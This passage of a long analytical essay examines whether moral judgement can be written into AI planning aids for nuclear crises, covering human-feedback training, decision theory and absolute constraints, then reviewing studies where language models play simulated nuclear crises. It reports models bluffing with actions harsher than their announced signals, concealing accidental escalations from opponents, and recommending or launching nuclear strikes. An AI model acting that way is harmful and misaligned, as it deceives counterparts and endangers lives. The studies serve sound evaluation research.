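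Language models learn partly from human feedback. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to score answers in line with these choices, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The scores therefore reflect the raters' values and the guidelines the developers give them. If officers rating draft briefings prefer a clear recommendation to a list of doubts, a planning aid trained on their ratings will tend to sound decisive.

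This method can also hide disagreement. Suppose seven raters in ten prefer a briefing that lists a strike as the first option, and three object that it ignores civilians. Training the model for the highest score may lead it to list the strike first almost every time. The president would see a firm ranking and have no way to know that three raters in ten had disagreed.

Prompts, the written instructions that operators give a language model when they use it, add another set of values. Operators might instruct the planning aid to preserve American forces and to limit civilian deaths where possible. The aid might well then rank a strike first, because the United States could lose its land-based missiles by waiting. If instructed to minimise expected deaths in every country, it might well rank waiting first instead. An official can read a prompt and change it within minutes, which makes it easier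 to examine than training. But training still influences how the model interprets the prompt, so reading the prompt reveals only some of the values that shape the model's output.

Investigators can ask specific questions about these choices. Procurement officials could require engineers to record the ratio of F to M that each alert level implies, the weights in the loss function, the raters' guidelines and every version of the prompt. Elected leaders could then reject a value they did not share before the system was in use. They might find it uncomfortable to approve a written figure for the value of foreign lives, but if they do not, a contractor may set one by accident.

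### What the National Academies found about such estimates

*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), the first part of the National Academies' study, assesses how far analysts can estimate the risk of nuclear war. Its committee concluded that there is little direct evidence of the probability because past examples are so rare. Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki offer limited information about a war with modern weapons. Analysts often have to rely on expert opinion alone, and the experts' biases can affect the results.

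The committee also found that people's preferences are often unstable. Psychologists have shown that people may form a preference while making a choice, and that small changes in wording can alter it. This is especially likely when they have no experience with that kind of decision. F and M are therefore hard to obtain even from a president willing to state them, because the answers might depend on how an aide phrased the question.

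The way a risk is presented also affects how people judge it. According to the National Academies, people tend to find a danger more alarming when it is described as "1 in 100" than as "1 per cent", because "1 in 100" makes them picture the event. Precise figures can seem more trustworthy than ranges, which may tempt analysts to hide their uncertainty. Fear also makes people see more risk, while anger makes them see less.

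The choice between two accurate measures can reverse an apparent trend. In American coal mining, accidental deaths per million tons of coal fell steadily while deaths per 1,000 miners rose, because each miner was producing more. A nuclear planning aid could report deaths per target destroyed, deaths as a share of the population or total deaths, and each measure might make a different option look best.

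The committee cites a review of war games that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran in the 1950s. Games conducted in detached, quantitative language were more likely to end in nuclear use than games with emotional realism and ethical discussion. The games could have differed in other ways, so the language may not have caused the difference, but the finding somewhat supports Roger Fisher's fear that staff-meeting language keeps a president from thinking about the people who would die.

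The second report describes a tool that STRATCOM uses to assess the risk that deterrence will fail with each nuclear-armed adversary. Analysts update it daily, and officials briefed the president directly on its results at least twice early in the Ukraine crisis. The tool is qualitative and combines information from many agencies. But the Pentagon's rules exclude accidental or inadvertent launches and the effects of new technologies such as AI from the tool's scope, so it would not have covered the sequence of events in the invented case.

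The committee still saw value in risk analysis, because it thought a good analysis exposes assumptions and makes people consider dependencies they might otherwise miss. Comparing the risks of two options may also be more useful than estimating the total risk of nuclear war. For instance, engineers don't need to know the yearly probability of an attack to test which of two warning displays more often leads officers to mistake a copied track for independent confirmation. But the National Academies warned that such results depend on assumptions, which analysts should state openly. The first report adds that risk information "does not and cannot dictate decisions", because decisions also depend on preferences and on how much risk a leader will accept.

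## Whether moral judgement can be fully written into a model

The rule for acting on a warning needs a number for the harm of each possible mistake. Engineers can always supply one, but a president might object that some moral considerations, such as the ban on killing civilians deliberately, do not behave like quantities. How strong this objection is depends on what people expect the model to do. They often confuse three abilities:

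- Predicting moral verdicts. A program could forecast that 80 per cent of voters would condemn a strike, perhaps from their age and party, without containing anything about why the strike might be wrong.
- Representing moral considerations. The program would contain what counts for and against the strike, such as civilian deaths and promises to allies, and would combine these in a way that a thoughtful person could accept.
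- Making a moral judgement. The program would itself conclude that the strike was wrong, and would do so for moral reasons, which some philosophers think a machine cannot have.

A model can predict people's moral judgements well without representing the reasons for them. DeVita's *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* cites a model that the cognitive scientist Marcel Binz and colleagues trained on about 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in psychology experiments. Those experiments tested abilities such as memory and learning, but researchers could train a model on answers to moral questions in the same way.

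According to DeVita, the philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg want researchers to survey people about which features of a decision are morally relevant, remove the features that reflect bias, and combine the results with ethical rules that programmers write in advance. Their example is the choice of who receives a donated kidney. Age, health and time on the waiting list are relevant, race and religion are not, and people disagree about a history of alcohol abuse. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the method could also work in law and the military.

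Researchers cannot rely on a survey to decide which features reflect bias, because most respondents may share the same bias. If respondents give little weight to foreign civilians, the researchers have to judge whether that is prejudice or reasonable loyalty. Also, nobody has experience of deciding on nuclear strikes comparable to doctors' long experience of allocating kidneys.

### The case for representation

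The simplest way to represent moral considerations is to give each possible outcome a number, multiply it by the outcome's probability and add up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a doctor choosing among three drugs for a skin complaint. Drug A will partly cure the patient. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which. If a partial cure counts as 90, a full cure as 100 and death as −100, drug A scores 90 and drugs B and C each score zero.

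The doctor should prescribe drug A, even though it is certainly not the best drug. Similarly, a president might send bombers into the air during a doubtful warning, even if that would not be the best response to either a real attack or a false alarm. The method leads to sensible caution in both cases.

According to the encyclopedia, the numbers can represent the strength of all the reasons for an outcome, including reasons that depend on who acts, as well as how good the results are. They can therefore reflect moral constraints. Suppose a leader could stop an enemy from deliberately killing five civilians only by deliberately killing one. A model that just counts killings would recommend killing the one. But engineers can describe the outcomes more fully and rank "I kill one" below "somebody else kills five". If the killing would instead stop the leader from killing five people later, the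 description also has to include when each killing happens.

The method philosophers call "consequentializing" turns a theory about right acts into a ranking of outcomes. Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010), in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, argue that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of theories that do not judge acts only by their results, but that other versions fit less easily. The standard method has difficulty with tragic dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, because it always selects at least one option as permissible. Walzer's leader with dirty hands chooses the best option and still commits a serious wrong. A ranking can put that option first, but it does not show that choosing it is still wrong.

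Engineers can also add constraints as separate rules. Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" checks each proposed attack before a robot fires. The software contains prohibitions and obligations from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It allows an attack only if an obligation requires it and no prohibition forbids it. It also estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon or firing position that would reduce that harm.

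A governor of this kind would block a direct attack on a city, but it would probably have allowed the strike in the invented case, because the targets were missile bases and the software would have accepted the false report that an attack was under way. It would also have needed a numerical limit on civilian harm, so people would still have had to weigh lives against military advantage.

People may also be unsure which moral theory is right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, treat this much like uncertainty about facts. They score each option on each theory by the strength of the moral reasons for it, multiply each score by how credible the theory is, and add the results. Suppose a president thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the right theory scores a strike 10 points higher than waiting, and a 20 per cent chance that it scores a strike 100 points lower. Relative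 to waiting, the strike scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so on this method the president should wait, even though the theory that favours striking is four times as credible.

This calculation assumes that a point is worth the same in both theories. When nobody can compare the points, MacAskill and colleagues suggest rescaling them so that both theories' scores have the same spread. If the president applied this method to just these two options, the gap between striking and waiting would become the same size in both theories, so the president would follow the more credible theory and strike. The method makes moral disagreement computable, but philosophers still have to argue about how to compare the theories.

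### Values with no common scale

Suppose a leader must choose between letting an ally lose its independence and fighting a war that would kill 300,000 people. After careful thought, the leader finds neither option better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better war plan that reduced the deaths to 299,000 would make fighting the better choice, but many people would still be undecided.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz treats this pattern as a sign that the options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Ruth Chang thinks people can still compare such options. She calls them "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others suspect that one option is better and the leader cannot tell which.

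If Raz or Chang is right, a model cannot represent the leader's values by giving each option a single number, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The standard method also assumes that if two options are both permissible, adding another option leaves them either both permissible or both impermissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, incommensurable values typically violate this assumption. For example, abandoning the ally and fighting the war that kills 300,000 are both permissible at first. Once the less deadly war becomes available, fighting the deadlier one is wrong, but abandoning the ally is still permissible.

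A modeller can respond by using a range of exchange rates between independence and lives. The program would rank one option above another only if every rate in the range supported that ranking. It would then always rank the less deadly war above the deadlier one, but might not rank either war against abandoning the ally. This represents the leader's values much better, though somebody has to choose the limits of the range, and the model would sometimes make no recommendation. The planning aid in the invented case would have been less misleading if it could have left striking and waiting unranked.

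### Moral knowledge without a rulebook

In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), the philosopher John McDowell argued that nobody can reduce a mature moral outlook to a set of rules. However carefully someone writes the rules, applying them mechanically will seem wrong in some cases, and any exception they add will need exceptions of its own. McDowell thinks that a virtuous person sees which feature of a situation matters most without working it out from a formula.

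A rule to protect the land-based missiles might be sensible in most wars. In the hypothetical case, a perceptive adviser might have realised that the rule mattered much less because submarines could retaliate even if the missiles were lost. An engineer could add that exception afterwards, but McDowell would expect the next crisis to require a different exception.

The argument is strongest against rules-based programs. A neural network learns from examples, a little like a child learning what counts as cruel, so McDowell's claim does not rule out that a network could match a good person's verdicts. But if a network left out the submarines, officials would find the omission harder to notice than they would in a rules-based program.

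DeVita thinks learning from examples is not enough either. He imagines doctors in an overwhelmed emergency department after a large road accident. They keep revising their priorities as patients deteriorate and new facts emerge, and he argues that this mixture of facts and moral demands is too complex to compute. In his view, people acquire the knowledge they need by living among other people, which software cannot do.

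Progress in AI could weaken DeVita's argument from complexity, because a later system may be able to do what an earlier one could not. He also cites cases in which chatbots gave dangerous advice to people at risk, but these show only that those particular systems failed. His claim about social experience is harder to test. A doctor may need years with patients to learn what they fear, but someone may then be able to describe those fears in a form that a program can use. DeVita's point is more persuasive about making a moral judgement than about predicting one.

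### Problems that people cannot agree how to state

A model needs a problem to solve before it can compare solutions. In 1973, the planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber used the term "wicked problem" for one whose stakeholders have conflicting interests and cannot agree on what the problem is. Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, apply the idea to nuclear weapons policy. They list several features of wicked problems:

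- People can explain the causes in several ways, and the explanation they choose determines the solution.
- Solutions are good or bad, rather than true or false.
- No immediate or final test shows whether a solution has worked.
- Every attempt has consequences, so people cannot learn by trial and error.
- One wicked problem may result from a different one.
- Leaders have "no right to be wrong", since so much depends on what they decide.

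In the invented case, one adviser could say the problem was how to save the missiles, which favours a strike, and another could say it was how to avoid starting a nuclear war, which favours waiting. An engineer could say it was how to find out whether the radar track was real, and recommend neither until someone had checked. The planning aid could compare options only after somebody had chosen one of these descriptions, and whoever instructed it to preserve American forces would already have chosen the first.

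Some questions within a wicked problem are not themselves wicked. For example, a model can estimate how many missiles would survive an attack even if people disagree about whether to own missiles. People also have to act without an agreed description of the problem, so Rittel and Webber's account does not by itself show that they would decide better than a model. It does show that when people hand the calculation to a program, someone is still responsible for what the program calculates.

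### A moral constraint under risk

Moral constraints are particularly hard to write into a model. Suppose engineers want the planning aid to follow the ban on deliberately killing civilians, and they count any breach as equivalent to a million deaths. If the program predicts that bombing a city would kill 300,000 people and save two million, it will recommend the attack, because the ban has become a large penalty that a greater benefit can outweigh.

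Walzer thinks that a supreme emergency can override the rights of innocent people. A model can roughly represent his view by giving the ban on killing them a finite weight, but a finite weight can't represent the view that the ban has no exceptions. It also makes the ban depend on a forecast. If the model wrongly predicts that an attack will save two million lives, that prediction can override the ban when people most need it.

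Engineers could make a program count each civilian death as more than one death, and raise that number until the program stopped recommending attacks that kill civilians. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, warns that giving a capable system false beliefs about value will affect its other conclusions too. A program that counted each civilian death as a thousand deaths, for instance, would also let 900 soldiers die to save one civilian.

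An alternative is to count breaking a moral constraint as infinitely bad, so that no finite benefit can justify it. But an infinite loss stays infinite when the program multiplies it by any probability above zero, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking the constraint would outweigh any number of lives saved.

The program might also be unable to rank its options. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith imagines a doctor choosing between three medicines that all cure a fatal disease but have a 20 per cent, 1 per cent and almost zero chance of causing a fatal reaction. The doctor should obviously choose the safest. But if a death counts as infinitely bad, all three have the same infinite expected loss, so comparing expected losses makes them equally acceptable. In a nuclear crisis, waiting also carries some chance of a later attack on civilians, so a planning aid might rate every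 option as infinitely bad.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) made the difficulty of dealing with uncertainty a central objection to absolute moral constraints. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) considers the possible answers. If any chance of breaching a constraint makes an act wrong, almost everything is wrong. If an act is wrong only when it is certain to breach the constraint, the constraint almost never applies. A probability threshold between these extremes seems more reasonable, but it can allow two acts separately and forbid them together.

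Suppose a program forbids any plan with more than a 5 per cent chance of breaking the constraint, and two strikes each carry an independent 4 per cent chance. The program allows both strikes if the planners enter them as separate plans, but forbids them if they are entered as a single plan, because the chance that at least one breaks the constraint is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or about 7.8 per cent.

Applying the constraint only to intentions may not avoid the problem. A pilot may know that he does not mean to kill civilians even if he does not know whether a bomb will kill them. But Huemer reports Jackson and Smith's doubt that people can be completely certain even of their own intentions. He thinks a defender could answer by limiting the constraint to conscious intentions, but the pilot may still be unsure whether the people he means to kill are innocent. A planning aid also could not infer a president's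 aims from the predicted deaths, which would be identical if two presidents ordered the same strike on the same base for different reasons. It would have to rely on what each president said.

### Repairs and their costs

Martin Smith, building on work by the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach, suggests giving each outcome two numbers instead of one. The program compares options by the first number and uses the second only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words. If the first number counts deaths and the second counts headaches, no quantity of headaches can outweigh a death. The doctor can now choose the safest medicine because its first number is best.

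This still gives tiny risks too much weight. A short drive to buy a friend painkillers carries a tiny chance of a fatal accident, so the program would forbid it however bad the headache was. Smith therefore considers ignoring risks below a threshold, but shows that the result can then depend on how someone lists the outcomes.

A program might have to decide whether to hand someone a pill from a pile of 10 million, of which ten are poisonous and the rest cure headaches. The program ignores any outcome less likely than 1 in 5 million. If it treats "a poisonous pill" as one outcome, the chance is 1 in a million and the program forbids handing over a pill. If it lists each poisonous pill separately, each has a chance of 1 in 10 million, and the program ignores all ten. If it also lists the harmless pills separately, it ignores every outcome and has nothing left to calculate. A planning aid that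 separately listed ten rare ways for a strike to hit a city could make the same mistake.

Smith's solution is to ignore a risk only if the outcome would be abnormal, meaning it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a working car would need such an explanation, but picking a poisonous pill from a pile that contains some would not, however large the pile. Splitting an outcome into smaller ones therefore no longer makes the risk disappear. By this standard, it might be wrong to ignore the risk that a missile warning is false, even at 97 per cent confidence that it is real, because warning systems have produced false alarms before. But an engineer would have to decide what counts as abnormal. The method would also forbid giving the friend a pill if just one in 10 million were poisonous, while allowing an equally dangerous drive.

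Barrington keeps small probabilities in the calculation and rounds the expected number of violations instead. If the calculation rounds to the nearest whole killing, some invented cases look like this:

| Chance of deliberately killing civilians | Number killed | Expected killings | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 300,000 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0 |
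| 1 in a million | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 per cent | 300,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

When the rounded figure is zero, the program can consider the other benefits and harms. A tiny chance of killing a billion people still counts, but it wouldn't if the program ignored all one-in-a-million risks. However, someone has to choose a unit of rounding that suits the context. If the program rounded to the nearest 20,000, the 9,000 expected killings in the last row would become zero. Someone could also divide one forbidden act into many small risks, each of which rounds to zero. Barrington suggests making the rounding finer as the risks accumulate, so the program would need to keep a record of what it had already done.

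Barrington's method also produces some odd advice. In one of his examples, Ronnie points a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger will kill her but save many other people. Otherwise, it will only frighten her. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives. If he knew whether the loaded chamber was next, he ought not to shoot either way. But if he does not know, the 1 per cent risk to Amber may round to zero, and the chance of saving many people then favours shooting. Barrington accepts this departure from standard decision theory and argues that it does not make such a system irrational.

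In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive, rather than choose, a threshold for how likely an act must be to be wrong before it is ruled out. He imagines someone who has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Breaking a promise counts as infinitely bad and keeping one as infinitely good. If the chance that she promised is at least 50 per cent, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of moral value, and more likely to reach some, so no reasonable person would choose the game. Below 50 per cent, this argument no longer rules out the game. The threshold is not arbitrary, but few people would think a 49 per cent chance of deliberately killing innocent people was low enough to consider a strike.

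Another repair is to limit the total weight of lesser harms. If the first headache counts as 1, the next as a half, the next as a quarter and so on, the total never reaches 2. A death that counts as 2 is then worse than any number of headaches, yet a tiny chance of death has only a tiny weight. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, consider this approach more promising than giving lives infinite weight. Its drawback is that later headaches count for less, although they hurt just as much. That may be tolerable for headaches, but in a nuclear decision the benefits on the other side are usually lives too, and a model that limited their total weight would give the ten-millionth death almost no weight.

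None of these repairs reproduces every judgement people make about risk and constraints, but an imperfect constraint can still be useful. Barrington argues that if an advanced system selects a plan to kill millions of innocent people, its developers are much more likely to have given it the wrong goals than to have discovered that the killing is right. A firm prohibition on such plans would therefore usually prevent an error. The strike in the invented case did not target civilians, so blocking it would have required a broader rule. A limit on predicted deaths might have worked, but it could also block retaliation that defenders of deterrence consider necessary.

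### The nuclear critics of calculation

Critics of nuclear strategy raised related objections long before anyone proposed an AI planning aid. Zagare (2017) recounts in *Explaining the Long Peace* that military analysts adopted game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, with little opposition. But Oskar Morgenstern, one of the theory's founders, and Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist who had written popular introductions to it, objected when strategists began to apply it to questions of war and peace.

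Burns (1965), in *Must Strategy and Conscience Be Disjoined?*, describes the three parts of Rapoport's *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) as a critique of theories of rational decision, an account of the hazards of strategic thinking, and a plea for understanding between the United States and the Soviet Union. Rapoport objected to giving probabilities to events such as a nuclear war, which has no history of repeated trials. He also thought that strategists treated the values in their calculations as given, when choosing them was the main moral question. He contrasted the strategist, who asks how to gain an advantage, with a critic who asks what sort of person one would become by gaining it.

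Rapoport used game theory to show its own limits. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two countries is better off arming, whatever the other does. If both calculate their interests correctly, both arm, and both end up worse off than if neither had. He concluded that people need a way of thinking in which conscience is central, and he called for "ideological disarmament". A strategist could reply that each country still has to protect itself if the other does not change its thinking.

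The political scientist Philip Green was more concerned with who chooses the assumptions. In "Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence", published in the magazine *Dissent*, he argued that only some of the American people's values could logically support a strategy of deterrence, so an analyst who called the strategy rational had already favoured those values over others. He developed this criticism in *Deadly Logic* (1966), arguing that deterrence theorists presented their political preferences as science. The planning aid in the invented case is open to the same criticism. It compared striking with waiting according to military aims, so its ranking could not show whether those aims should come first.

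In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by following a procedure, from choosing, which requires judgement. He recounts a debate in which the AI pioneer John McCarthy asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought that people understand one another partly because they have human bodies and because others have treated them as human beings. But his main claim was that computers ought not to perform some tasks even if they could. Better software would not refute that claim, and anyone who rejects it has to explain why performance is all that matters when a decision may kill thousands of people.

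### Trade-offs that people leave unstated

A defender of models can reply that human judgement makes the same trade-offs without stating them. A president who orders a strike at 97 per cent confidence accepts a 3 per cent chance of killing several hundred thousand people for nothing. Refusing to write down a number does not remove that risk, and it may hide how much people disagree. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) points out that an enemy with different values may not share one's own estimate of how much damage is enough to deter an attack, and that the level can change as threats change. Officials on the same side could also agree that a plan must keep losses "acceptable" while having very different numbers in mind.

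Unaided judgement also has faults that a model might correct. Unal and colleagues observe that people in a crisis rely on mental shortcuts and often act on gut feeling. Two presidents, or the same president on different days, might treat identical evidence differently. Rapoport and Green wanted strategists to expose their assumptions, and a well-documented model could help them do so.

But the reply does not prove that every human choice follows a hidden formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if someone's choices meet certain consistency conditions, mathematicians can represent them as maximising some set of numbers. Incommensurable values can break those conditions. A leader may then have no fixed exchange rate between independence and lives, even though each choice limits what the rate could be. A modeller who insists on a single rate would be adding to the leader's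 values.

A president could still test a provisional judgement by using a model to show which exchange rates favour striking and which favour waiting, then asking whether any of them are defensible. This would have helped little with the false warning in the invented case, because on the earlier figures that include an enemy counterattack, a 97 per cent chance of attack favours striking whether foreign deaths count fully or not at all. The correct chance, 3 per cent, favours waiting.

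## How language models choose in simulated nuclear crises

The planning aid in the invented case could rank a strike above waiting even if nobody had told it how to weigh foreign lives against American missiles, because training leaves a language model with tendencies. Researchers look for these tendencies by describing a crisis to a model and recording what it chooses. Three studies from 2026 did this for crises involving nuclear weapons, and their results seem to conflict. In one, models used nuclear weapons or threatened cities with them in almost every game. In another, models chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers. In the third, some models launched far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

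In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented countries while another model described the consequences. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons, according to the team's Stanford HAI policy brief, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). Xu and colleagues found similar results with 12 newer models in 2025.

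### Payne's crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, with one having many more warheads and the other a larger army. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

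Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model went through three steps:

1. It assessed the situation and how far it could trust its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced a move, called the signal, and chose a real one, called the action.

Payne could measure bluffing because the models' actions could differ from their signals. Claude's mild actions usually matched its signals, but its mid-range actions went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time.

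The models chose from an "escalation ladder" of 30 options, adapted from one by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Each option had a score, but the models received only a written description. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for military targets on the battlefield, while strategic attacks in this game hit the enemy's capital and cities.

| Score | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
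| 0 | All forces return to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven kinds of diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear alerts, deployments, tests and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes on military targets |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of a strategic attack |
| 1,000 | Strategic nuclear war |

Payne also added accidents. When a model chose an action scoring 125 or more, there was a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with one that was one to three steps higher. The chance depended on the model's estimate of the risk of miscalculation. Only the model whose action was replaced was informed of the accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that a move had been unintended.

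The table shows how often each model reached the upper part of the ladder in its 14 games:

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 or above | 86 per cent | 79 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 850 or above | 64 per cent | 29 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 1,000 | Never | 7 per cent | 14 per cent |

At least one side reached 450 or higher in 95 per cent of games, and 850 or higher in 76 per cent. Payne describes the 95 per cent figure as tactical nuclear use, but it also counts the threats at 850 and 950, so it may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Models reached strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its choices of 950 and 725.

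No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. Payne concludes that none chose accommodation or withdrawal. That depends partly on how the ladder scores moves, because models chose to return their forces to their original positions 45 times, about 7 per cent of all moves. The ladder scores this as zero rather than as a concession, but a diplomat might well call it a withdrawal. Still, no model proposed a ceasefire, which was one of the eight concessions.

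Deadlines seemed to affect GPT-5.2 more than the other two models. It reached 450 in all eight games with a deadline but in only one of the six without. In a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote on the last turn that nuclear use was "extremely dangerous" but chose it because the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". Payne suspects that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for nuclear use instead of a firm ban, though he cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. If it does, an adviser that seemed cautious in peacetime tests could be much less cautious in a real crisis, when a president has only minutes to decide.

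### What the rules rewarded

Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action usually gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. A game could also end in surrender, in all-out nuclear war by both sides or at the turn limit, but not in a negotiated settlement. Strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score.

Some of the models' instructions also encouraged nuclear use. One scenario stated that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another stated that the nuclear taboo, the shared norm against using nuclear weapons, "exists for good reason", but that a country facing destruction had to consider every option.

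A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the simulation's accidents because they could only make a move more aggressive. An accident could turn a model's threat against the enemy's forces, scored 350, into a nuclear strike, scored 450. The published totals count these accidental moves together with the ones models chose. In both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars, the game ended before the model could respond to the accident.

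According to the post, even the most aggressive model reached 450 in at most 11 per cent of its moves. This is compatible with the 95 per cent figure for games, because games averaged about 31 moves. If each move had an independent 9 per cent chance of reaching 450, about 95 per cent of 31-move games would include at least one such move.

Press reports omitted some of these distinctions. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons. In the paper, that figure covers all 268 nuclear-level moves with an observable response, including alerts and threats. For moves at 450 or above, it was 18 per cent.

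The models themselves, as well as the rules, must have affected how the games went, because the same incentives produced very different behaviour. In a scenario about keeping allies, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, the game reached 850 and ended after 16 turns.

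### Single decisions with real countries

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models for single recommendations instead of having them play a long game. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, which has advertised a language model for military planning. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, with 76 about crisis escalation and 25 each about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping other countries from acquiring them.

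The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the decision-maker's country and adding sentences. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, which produced 380,560 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The Chinese models ERNIE and GLM recommended threatening or using nuclear force in 8 per cent and 23 per cent of their answers, respectively. Most of these answers recommended a threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear force most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

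Part of the difference from Payne's results comes from counting answers instead of games. If each move carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of 31-move games would include it. The rest of the difference could come from the models, the rules or the way a crisis builds up over many turns.

How often the models chose nuclear options depended heavily on which country they were advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, these options made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States across all eight models. Every model except Claude chose them most often for North Korea. Claude chose them more often for France and Pakistan than for North Korea.

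These differences could reflect prejudice learned from the models' training text, or accurate knowledge. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. When the researchers reran some of the prompts, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore do not call the differences bias. But even accurate knowledge of a country's doctrine does not show that the doctrine is right, which matters when a model recommends what the country should do.

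Adding sentences to the scenarios had smaller effects. One version of each escalation scenario said that the country's survival was in danger and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. A version that mentioned a tactical strike instead of a strategic one had a significant effect only on DeepSeek.

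Models also often gave different answers to the same prompt. They gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, with rates from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, but this probably explains little of the inconsistency, because the models showed little preference for any place in the list in the escalation scenarios.

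A model that was restrained in a crisis did not necessarily favour restraint elsewhere. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The multiple-choice format may have contributed to the refusals. When the researchers allowed "none of the above", every arms-control answer that took this option proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

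The format also did not include requests for more information. In the invented case, asking for it might have been the best advice at minute 11, because the president needed to know whether the radar track was real.

### Reasoning in Japanese

The moral question is starker in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). Two invented countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource called "oranium", and only Alpha has nuclear weapons. The model advises Alpha in the final round. A launch guarantees victory and destroys Beta, which cannot retaliate. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect the model "to WIN", and does not mention civilians, ethics or suffering.

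Touchent tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and situation. The table gives the launch rates of four of them in English, followed by Japanese:

| Alpha's position | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini Pro 3.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 90%, then 43% | 97%, then 90% | 100% in both | 100% in both |
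| Level with Beta | 0% in both | 93%, then 17% | 100% in both | 100%, then 93% |
| Winning easily | 0% in both | 40%, then 0% | 53%, then 13% | 100%, then 97% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 also launched less often in Japanese. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language. Switching from English did not always reduce launches, since Gemini Pro launched every time in French when Alpha was winning easily.

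A further experiment separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning. With Alpha winning easily, Touchent instructed Sonnet to do all its analysis in one language:

| Prompt | Reasoning | Launch rate |
|---|---|---|
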